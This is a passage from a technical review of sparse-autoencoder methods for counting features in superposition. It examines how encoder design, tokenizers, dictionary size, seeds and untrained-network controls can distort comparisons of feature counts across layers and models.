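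An encoder normally scores each latent by a dot product, which grows with the length of the activation vector. Naihin and Stambler replaced it with

score = ‖x‖^a cos(x, w)

plus scale and bias terms. Here x is the centred activation vector and w is the latent's encoder direction. With a = 1, the score is the usual dot product, and with a = 0 it ignores length. They let training choose a and compared the result with an ordinary BatchTopK dictionary. Each dictionary had 65,536 latents for layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, and each explained about 77% of the variance.

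The learned exponent a was 0.26 when all latents shared it and averaged 0.08 when each had its own. The ordinary dictionary had 55,789 latents with no counterpart in the new one, and 86% of their activations came from the quarter of tokens with the longest vectors. When Naihin and Stambler used the best single latent to detect a labelled property, average accuracy was 81% with the new dictionary and 67% with the ordinary one. Almost all latents were live in both dictionaries, so counting live latents would not have shown this difference.

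The latents that fire on long vectors may still be meaningful. A language model judged about a fifth of the latents interpretable in each dictionary, and the detection tests covered only eight datasets. Length also carries some useful information. The ordinary dictionary was better at detecting sentiment. Training also tended to fail when a was fixed at 0, because the decoder still had to reproduce each vector's length.

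One of their experiments bears directly on comparisons between layers. They trained smaller dictionaries, with 16,384 latents, and turned off the extra loss term that revives dead latents. The table shows the share of latents that stayed live, with a separate exponent for each latent in the new encoder:

| Layer of Qwen3-8B | Ordinary encoder | New encoder |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 39.0% | 58.9% |
| 18 | 17.2% | 27.6% |
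| 27 | 21.7% | 71.9% |

Layer 9 has nearly twice as many live latents as layer 27 with the ordinary encoder, but layer 27 has the most with the new one. The network is the same, so the way an encoder treats vector length can reverse an apparent trend with depth. The middle layer has a low count with both encoders.

Comparisons between widths may have a similar problem. The new encoder's average advantage in detection accuracy was 5.3 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B, 11.7 for Qwen3-4B and 9.2 for Qwen3-8B, and it varied little with the expansion factor. If ordinary dictionaries for wider models use more latents for vector length, fewer are left for other features.

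These results may not apply to Pythia, which uses LayerNorm. The advantage disappeared in the deep layers of Pythia-2.8B, Pythia-6.9B and Falcon-7B. Naihin and Stambler suspect that LayerNorm preserves some information about length, but they did not test this directly. They also did not test dictionaries with an activation penalty, such as those for Pythia-70M.

Long vectors can distort F even when the dictionary is good, because F weights each latent by its total activation. In the 256-token passages from the earlier example, suppose that each ordinary token activates 32 perpendicular latents equally, while the first token activates a single latent of its own. That latent would receive 14% of the total activation. If F were 5,000 without the first token, including that token would reduce F to about 2,300.

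### Latents per token and per byte

Rescaling activations does not correct for differences between tokenizers. L0 is the average number of active latents per token, but a token can be a whole word in one model and part of a word in another. Dividing L0 by the average number of bytes per token gives active latents per byte of text, which might seem a fairer measure.

In a hypothetical example, a passage of 1,200 bytes contains 240 words. Tokenizer A splits it into 300 tokens averaging 4 bytes, and tokenizer B splits it into 400 tokens averaging 3 bytes. In both models, each word activates 20 latents on its last token only. Another 10 latents represent the context, such as the language of the passage, and are active on every token.

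| | Tokenizer A | Tokenizer B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations of word latents | 4,800 | 4,800 |
| Activations of context latents | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| Active latents per token (L0) | 26 | 22 |
| Active latents per byte | 6.5 | 7.3 |

The models represent the same features, but the one with tokenizer B has a lower L0 and more active latents per byte. L0 is lower because the word latents' activations are spread over more tokens. The count per byte is higher because the context latents fire again on every additional token. Counts per byte therefore suit features that occur once per word, and counts per token suit features that stay active throughout a passage. A dictionary usually contains both kinds of feature.

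F also changes. If all activations have the same strength, the context latents' share of the total rises from 38% to 45%. Counting each latent at most once per passage would avoid the repetition but ignore how often a latent is active.

Fixing L0 does not make the models comparable either. With 32 active latents per token, a TopK dictionary would use 9,600 activations to describe the passage with tokenizer A and 12,800 with tokenizer B. A lower reconstruction error for the second model could come from the extra activations.

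Tokenizers can also change what a network has to represent. If one model receives a word as a single token and another receives it as three, the second has to combine them. It probably does this in its early layers, where Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that detect particular phrases. A model whose tokenizer splits words more finely could therefore have more features in its early layers. A larger vocabulary reduces the need to combine tokens, though it barely changes the lowest possible overlap between token vectors.

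This difference would be real, but attributing it to width or architecture would be a mistake. The tokenizer does not confound comparisons among the Pythia models, which share one, but it does affect comparisons between families such as Gemma and Llama. None of the measurements described so far changed only the tokenizer, so we cannot tell from them how large its effect is.

### Evaluation text and context length

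The choice of text partly determines which features are counted. Shi and colleagues define the degree of superposition for a given distribution of feature values, which differs between collections of text. In a sample of English news, latents for French or computer code hardly fire, so F will usually be lower than in a mixed sample. Bereska and colleagues add that the text used to train the SAE should match the text the network normally processes. Otherwise, the dictionary may lack latents for features the network uses.

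Detecting rare features requires large samples. Bricken and colleagues report that their latents typically fired on between one in a thousand and one in a million tokens. The Pythia-70M measurement used 20,000 short texts, or about 2.5 million tokens. A latent that fires independently on one token in a million has about a 92% chance of firing at least once in a sample of that size.

However, many latents follow the topic of a text, so they do not fire independently on each token. Suppose a topic occurs in one text out of 100,000 and its latent fires on every token of that text. The latent is then active on one token in 100,000, so 2.5 million tokens should contain about 25 activations. But if those tokens come from 20,000 texts, the chance that any of the texts includes the topic is only 18%. For such features, the number of separate texts matters more than the number of tokens. Bricken and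 colleagues trained their SAEs on 250 tokens from each of 40 million passages, and they suspect that taking too many tokens from one passage contributes to dead latents.

A sample of short texts misses features that need a long context, and it has a larger share of first tokens. First tokens make up 0.8% of positions at 128 tokens per text, compared with 0.1% at 1,024, so first-token outliers have more influence on both the scaling and F when texts are short.

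Cutting texts at a fixed number of tokens can also give models with different tokenizers different amounts of text. A limit of 256 tokens would give the model with tokenizer A about 1,024 bytes of each text and the model with tokenizer B only 768. Cutting by characters before tokenizing, as Bereska and colleagues did, would give every model the same text.

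## Dictionary size, sparsity and random controls

The number of effective features, F, cannot exceed the number of latents in the dictionary, so features per dimension, ψ, cannot exceed the expansion factor. A dictionary of 32,768 latents allows ψ to reach 64 in a layer with 512 dimensions but only 16 in a layer with 2,048. Suppose both layers have 20 equally active features per dimension. The dictionary has room for the narrow layer's 10,240 features but not for the wide layer's 40,960, so the wide layer's measured ψ will be at most 16. Measured ψ would therefore appear to fall with width even though both layers have the same number of features per dimension.

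A fixed expansion factor gives every layer the same ceiling on ψ, but it can also produce a flat trend regardless of what the networks represent. A fixed dictionary size can similarly produce a falling trend. Suppose that F is always a fifth of the dictionary size. With 64 latents per dimension, ψ will be 12.8 at every width. With 32,768 latents at every width, ψ will halve each time the width doubles. Interpreting either trend therefore requires knowing how F changes with dictionary size within a single network.

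### Counts under different settings

Bereska and colleagues tested this on the parity task they also used for dropout, in networks with 64 hidden neurons. They trained SAEs with 32 to 1,024 latents and sparsity weights λ from 0.01 to 10. With λ at 0.1 or more, F levelled off as the dictionary grew, and at λ = 10 the penalty suppressed the features altogether. At λ = 0.01, F kept growing over the whole range, which they attribute to SAEs dividing single features into ever finer pieces. They compare this to measuring a coastline, whose measured length increases as the ruler gets shorter.

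The plateau is encouraging, but it does not show that λ = 0.1 is safe elsewhere, because the effect of λ depends on the scale of the activations and such a small task has far fewer fine distinctions for an SAE to learn than text does.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, found no plateau in the number of live latents when they trained larger transcoders on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They counted a latent as live if it fired at least once in a million tokens. They trained some transcoders for single layers and others whose latents could write to several layers, with about 4,000 or 32,000 latents. Nearly all latents were live at both sizes, so a dictionary eight times as large had roughly eight times as many live latents.

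Bushnaq and colleagues decompose the network's weights instead of its activations. Their method writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, called subcomponents, and learns to estimate which of them matter on each token. When they ran it with 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times the number of subcomponents in their main decomposition, the number of live subcomponents stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, and sparsity and reconstruction quality hardly changed.

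The extra subcomponents stay unused because training tests the weight decomposition more strictly than it tests a transcoder. A transcoder only has to be accurate with its inactive latents switched off. In the weight decomposition, the network must also give the right output when any combination of the subcomponents marked unimportant is partly on, including combinations chosen to cause the largest error. If the method replaced one subcomponent with ten near-copies for different contexts and marked only one as important at a time, switching on the other nine would make the output far too large. Transcoders have no such requirement, and *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which introduced a predecessor of the method, remarks that there is no upper limit on the number of latents a transcoder should have.

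The steady subcomponent count suggests that the growth in live transcoder latents comes from the transcoders rather than the network. Bushnaq and colleagues also found geometric evidence that the additional latents split existing features. But subcomponents are pieces of weight matrices rather than directions in activation space, so their count can't be converted into features per dimension. The count also depends on the definition of "live". Using a threshold on average importance, Bushnaq and colleagues count about 10,000 of the main decomposition's 38,912 subcomponents as live.

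### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting occurs when a larger dictionary replaces one broad latent with several narrower ones. The sparsity penalty can reward splitting even in a layer without superposition. For example, a two-dimensional layer might have two features with perpendicular directions. Each feature is present on half of all inputs, independently of the other, and always has a strength of 1.

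Two latents, one for each feature, reconstruct every activation exactly. Three latents can also do this if one fires when only the first feature is present, one when only the second is present, and one when both are. The joint latent points halfway between the two features. On inputs with both features, its activation is √2, while two separate latents have a total activation of 2.

| | Two latents | Three latents |
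|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Average total activation | 1 | 0.85 |
| L0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| F | 2 | 2.96 |
| ψ | 1 | 1.48 |

The larger dictionary is sparser and just as accurate, but it gives a ψ well above 1 for a layer whose features do not overlap. An SAE can learn this solution only if its encoder and decoder use different directions. Bereska and colleagues used the same directions for both in the SAEs they trained, which rules out this particular solution. Dictionaries from other sources may not have this constraint.

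Absorption occurs when a narrow latent replaces a broader latent on some inputs. Suppose the feature "animal" is present on 100 tokens and "bird" on 40 of them. An SAE could use an animal latent on all 100 tokens and a bird latent on 40. But its sparsity penalty is smaller if the bird latent's direction includes the animal direction and the animal latent stays off for birds. If the two features are perpendicular and have a strength of 1, absorption raises F from 1.82 to 2.00. There are two live latents in both cases, so counting them would not reveal the change.

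### Dead latents and seeds

Dead latents lower the ceiling on F. In the SAEs for the MLP outputs of Pythia-70M, the shares of latents that were live on the sample used to count them limit ψ to about 28 in layer 1 and 16 in layer 3. These limits may come from how the SAEs were trained rather than from the network, because good training can keep nearly all latents alive. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) report that only 0.1% of latents were dead in their fully trained dictionaries of 73,728 latents for Gemma 2 2B.

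An SAE's random starting weights, set by its seed, also affect the dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues cite Paulo and Belrose (2025), who found that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features. After 5% of training, one of Korznikov and colleagues' own dictionaries explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, although most of its decoder directions were still close to their random starting points. The features may differ because two dictionaries with different starting points could reconstruct the activations equally well using different directions.

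F might still be similar for every seed, because it depends only on how activation is shared among the latents. But if F has a standard deviation of 5% across seeds, two layers measured once each would have to differ by about 14% for the difference to be statistically significant at the 95% level. With five seeds per layer, a difference of about 6% would be enough.

### Are identical settings enough?

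Bereska and colleagues defend comparisons under identical settings by arguing that changing the settings shifts all measurements systematically. This holds if the change multiplies F by a similar factor in every layer. But suppose F grows with dictionary size to the power 0.9 in one layer and 0.6 in another. Going from 4,000 to 32,000 latents multiplies F by 6.5 in the first layer and by 3.5 in the second. If the first layer had 20% fewer effective features than the second with the small dictionary, it will have about 49% more with the large one. The order of the layers reverses even though both have the same settings in each comparison. The order of Naihin and Stambler's live latent counts for layers 9 and 27 of Qwen3-8B also reversed when they changed the encoder.

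Korznikov and colleagues provide a clearer test because they used artificial activations whose true features they knew. Each activation vector had 100 dimensions and was a sum of about 20 active features out of 3,200, all with random directions. The dictionaries had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the true values. All features were equally frequent in one dataset, while in the other their frequencies ranged from about 1 in 300,000 to 1 in 16. A feature counted as recovered if some latent had nearly the same direction.

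| Type of SAE | Recovered, equal frequencies | Recovered, unequal frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 3 features (0.1%) | 7–9% |
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |

If the two datasets came from two layers of a network, the layers would have the same width, the same number of features and identical dictionaries. Yet the layer with unequal frequencies would appear to have at least 70 times as many recoverable features as the other with BatchTopK, and fewer than half as many with TopK.

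F counts a latent whether or not it matches a feature, so it can be high when recovery is low. If the BatchTopK dictionary used its latents about equally on the first dataset, F would be close to 3,200 even though the dictionary had found only three features. F would match the true number of features only because the researchers had set the dictionary size to that number. Repeating the experiment with smaller and larger dictionaries would show whether F depends on the number of features or the number of latents.

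The same settings can also suit one layer better than another. If a dictionary uses 32 active latents per token, a layer with 20 active features leaves it 12 extra latents that can split features. In a layer with 60 active features, the dictionary has to merge some or leave them out.

### Matching dictionaries by quality

A researcher can tune each layer's dictionary to meet the same standard instead of using identical settings for every layer, but the result depends on the standard chosen.

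Matching L0 is the simplest option with a TopK dictionary, but it doesn't account for differences between layers in the number of active features. L0 also affects how well an SAE recovers features. On an artificial benchmark with correlated features, Korznikov and colleagues measured the average cosine between each true feature and its closest latent. Raising the number of active latents from 20 to 100 increased this average from 0.64 to 0.83 for TopK and from 0.32 to 0.49 for BatchTopK.

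Dictionaries with the same explained variance can still find different shares of the features. In the artificial dataset with unequal frequencies, all four types of SAE that Korznikov and colleagues tested explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered several times as many features as the other three. The recovered features were mostly the most frequent ones. A layer with many rare features could therefore have a high explained variance and a feature count that is much too low.

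The loss preserved measures how well the dictionary keeps what the network uses. It compares the rise in prediction loss when reconstructions replace the activations with the rise when zeros replace them. Scores are hard to compare across sites because zeros raise the loss more at some sites than at others. Suppose a model's loss is 3, zeros in the residual stream raise it to 10, and zeros in one MLP's output raise it to 3.5. A dictionary that preserves 95% then adds 0.35 to the loss in the residual stream but only 0.025 at the MLP. One can match dictionaries on the absolute rise in loss instead, although errors in early layers still pass through more of the network than errors in late ones.

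Description length is the number of bits needed to transmit the activations by means of the latents. If b bits encode the strength of each active latent and D is the dictionary size, then approximately

bits per token = L0 × (b + log₂ D)

With 32 active latents out of 32,768 and 8 bits for each strength, the description takes 32 × (8 + 15) = 736 bits. Doubling the dictionary adds one bit per active latent, so it shortens the description only if L0 falls by more than 4% at the same accuracy. A researcher could choose the dictionary with the shortest description for each layer at a fixed accuracy, then compare F.

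This rule discourages some of the splitting that the sparsity penalty encourages. In the example with two perpendicular features, the three-latent dictionary had the lower L0 and the lower penalty. But if each latent's presence is encoded separately, that dictionary takes 2.43 bits per input and the correct two-latent dictionary takes 2, so the rule favors the correct one. The rule does not prevent all splitting, because the joint latent would shorten the description if the two features nearly always occurred together. The result also depends on the accuracy the researcher requires.

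Of these four standards, explained variance and loss preserved are best for detecting a dictionary that misses too much, while description length can detect one with more latents than it needs. L0 detects neither problem, so a comparison at equal L0 should also include a measure of reconstruction quality.

### SAEs on untrained networks

Even well-matched dictionaries can produce counts that depend little on what a network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this by training SAEs on transformers with random weights. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and TopK dictionaries with 64 latents per dimension and 32 active latents per token.

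One random version of each model replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. A second kept the trained token vectors and randomized the rest, and a third used the model's published weights from before training. A control used the trained model but gave every token a new random vector each time it occurred, so that an SAE could not find anything consistent about individual tokens.

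A language model then wrote descriptions of 100 latents from each SAE and used them to judge which tokens activated each latent. Its scores for the random networks were close to those for the trained ones and far above those for the control. Reconstruction quality was also broadly similar. Further tests on Pythia-160M, with 16 to 128 latents per dimension, gave similar results.

One measure did separate the trained networks from the random ones. Heap and colleagues calculated how evenly each latent's strongest activations were spread over different tokens in the vocabulary. In trained networks, the spread increased with depth, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract features. In random networks, the spread did not increase with depth and was generally lower, so their latents mostly responded to one or a few tokens.

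A random network can produce such latents because it preserves much of the structure in its input. Suppose that the input is a combination of sparse features, x = Dz, where z contains the feature values and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The same sparse features are present, but their directions are new. Even an untrained network also has far more token vectors than residual stream dimensions. A ψ above 1 could therefore be correct for an untrained network without being evidence of learning.

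The experiment refutes the argument that an SAE with interpretable latents and good reconstructions must have found features the network learned to compute. It does not show that trained networks lack superposition. The difference in how latents spread over tokens is evidence that training changes what the networks represent.

The most useful control for comparisons between layers would be to measure F in an untrained, randomly initialized network too. For example, F might be 6,000 in an early layer and 3,000 in a late layer of the trained network, and 4,000 and 2,000 in the same layers of the untrained one. The early layer has twice as many effective features in both networks, so training need not be the cause of the trend. Subtracting the untrained network's counts from the trained network's would be a mistake, because training may replace token features instead of adding to them.

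The choice of random network also affects the comparison. Heap and colleagues found that networks with newly drawn weights resembled trained ones more than networks at initialisation did. They suspect this is because the new weights have the same scale as the trained ones. A control with differently scaled weights could introduce the activation-scale problems that the comparison is meant to avoid.

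### Random dictionaries on trained networks

Korznikov and colleagues did the reverse and fitted partly random dictionaries to trained networks. In one baseline, they fixed the decoder's directions at random values and trained only the rest of the SAE. In another, they fixed the encoder's directions instead. In the third, they let the decoder's directions move but kept their cosine similarity with their starting values at 0.8 or above.

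The table gives averages over three seeds for BatchTopK dictionaries in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 160. The probe used the single best latent to detect a property, and random guessing would score 0.5. The editing score measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a city, for example, without altering other facts about it.

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probe accuracy | Editing score |
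|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder kept near random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Decoder fixed | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder fixed | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

(The fixed decoder's directions were random but followed the covariance of real activations. With uniformly random directions, the explained variance was 0.430.)

The paper overstates its result when it concludes that the baselines match fully trained SAEs. It uses different baselines for different scores, and no baseline matches the trained SAEs on all three. Across the models and layers tested, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probe accuracy and 20 of 30 on editing.

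The baseline with the best overall results is also less random than it sounds. Its decoder directions must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 to their starting points, but each can still have a cosine of 0.6 to a direction perpendicular to its starting point. Two random directions in this layer's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the decoder's directions could move a long way towards real features. With a limit of 0.95, which allows a cosine of only 0.31 to the perpendicular direction, the explained variance fell to 0.691 and the editing score to 0.681.

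The experiment shows that good probing, editing or interpretability scores don't prove that an SAE has learned the network's feature directions. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs in general. The experiment also isn't evidence against superposition, because a random dictionary doesn't measure how many features the network has.

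The results are a stronger objection to counting live latents, because the count did not distinguish learned directions from random ones. Only 0.5% of latents were dead with a fixed decoder and 1% with a fixed encoder, so these dictionaries all had about 32 live latents per dimension, the same as the fully trained one. F may have the same problem, because it also ignores directions. Explained variance, however, shows that the fixed decoder describes the layer much worse.

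A score can also be more informative in one layer than in another. In layer 12, the editing score was 0.720 for the trained dictionary and 0.554 for the one with a fixed decoder. In layer 19, the scores were 0.512 and 0.493. A researcher who used this test to check that the dictionaries for both layers were equally good would have little power to detect a bad one in layer 19.

### Repeatable scores

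A score can be repeatable without measuring the right thing. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) measures how repeatable the common scores are by running each evaluation in SAEBench, a standard collection, five times on the same Gemma Scope dictionary of about 65,000 latents, changing only the evaluation's random seed.

The scores for probing with five latents and for editing each had a standard deviation of at most 0.3% of their average, so a single run can detect differences of about 0.01. Automated interpretability scores were also reliable enough for almost any plausible comparison. Two other types of test often needed an average over several runs. One measures whether switching off latents removes a misleading cue from a classifier, and the other measures whether switching off the latents for one class leaves the classifiers for other classes intact. None of the scores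 separated dictionaries as clearly and stably as reconstruction error.

In this audit, random noise in the evaluation was small enough to rank dictionaries by most of these scores. The audit does not show that a higher score means better recovery of features, and it does not cover the noise from training a new SAE, which can be much larger. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiment, accuracy with five latents had a standard deviation of 0.025 over three seeds, at least eight times the audit's figure for repeated evaluations of one dictionary.

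### What a fair comparison should report

These problems suggest a minimum for any comparison of F or ψ between layers, widths or architectures:

- **Sweeps.** The results should cover at least three dictionary sizes and three values of L0. If the layers differ in width, they should include both a fixed dictionary size and a fixed expansion factor. A trend that reverses within the sweep is not evidence of a difference between the networks.
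- **Seeds.** Each setting needs several SAEs with different starting weights, and the report should give the spread of F as well as its average. Comparisons between architectures also need several separately trained networks of each kind.
- **An untrained network.** The researchers should repeat the measurement on a version with random weights of the same scale, using the same text and settings.
- **Reconstruction quality at each layer.** This means the explained variance, the rise in prediction loss, the L0 and the share of live latents for every dictionary, not an average over the network. The rise in loss is meaningful only for the trained network, because a random one predicts badly with or without an SAE.

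Training the full set of dictionaries takes a lot of compute. Three sizes, three values of L0 and three seeds make 27 dictionaries per layer, or 324 for a six-layer model and its untrained version. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one A100 GPU for each of their dictionaries. At that rate, all 324 would take nearly 3,900 hours. Dictionaries for a model as small as Pythia-70M should take much less time. For larger models, researchers could run the full sweep on only the few layers that their claim depends on.
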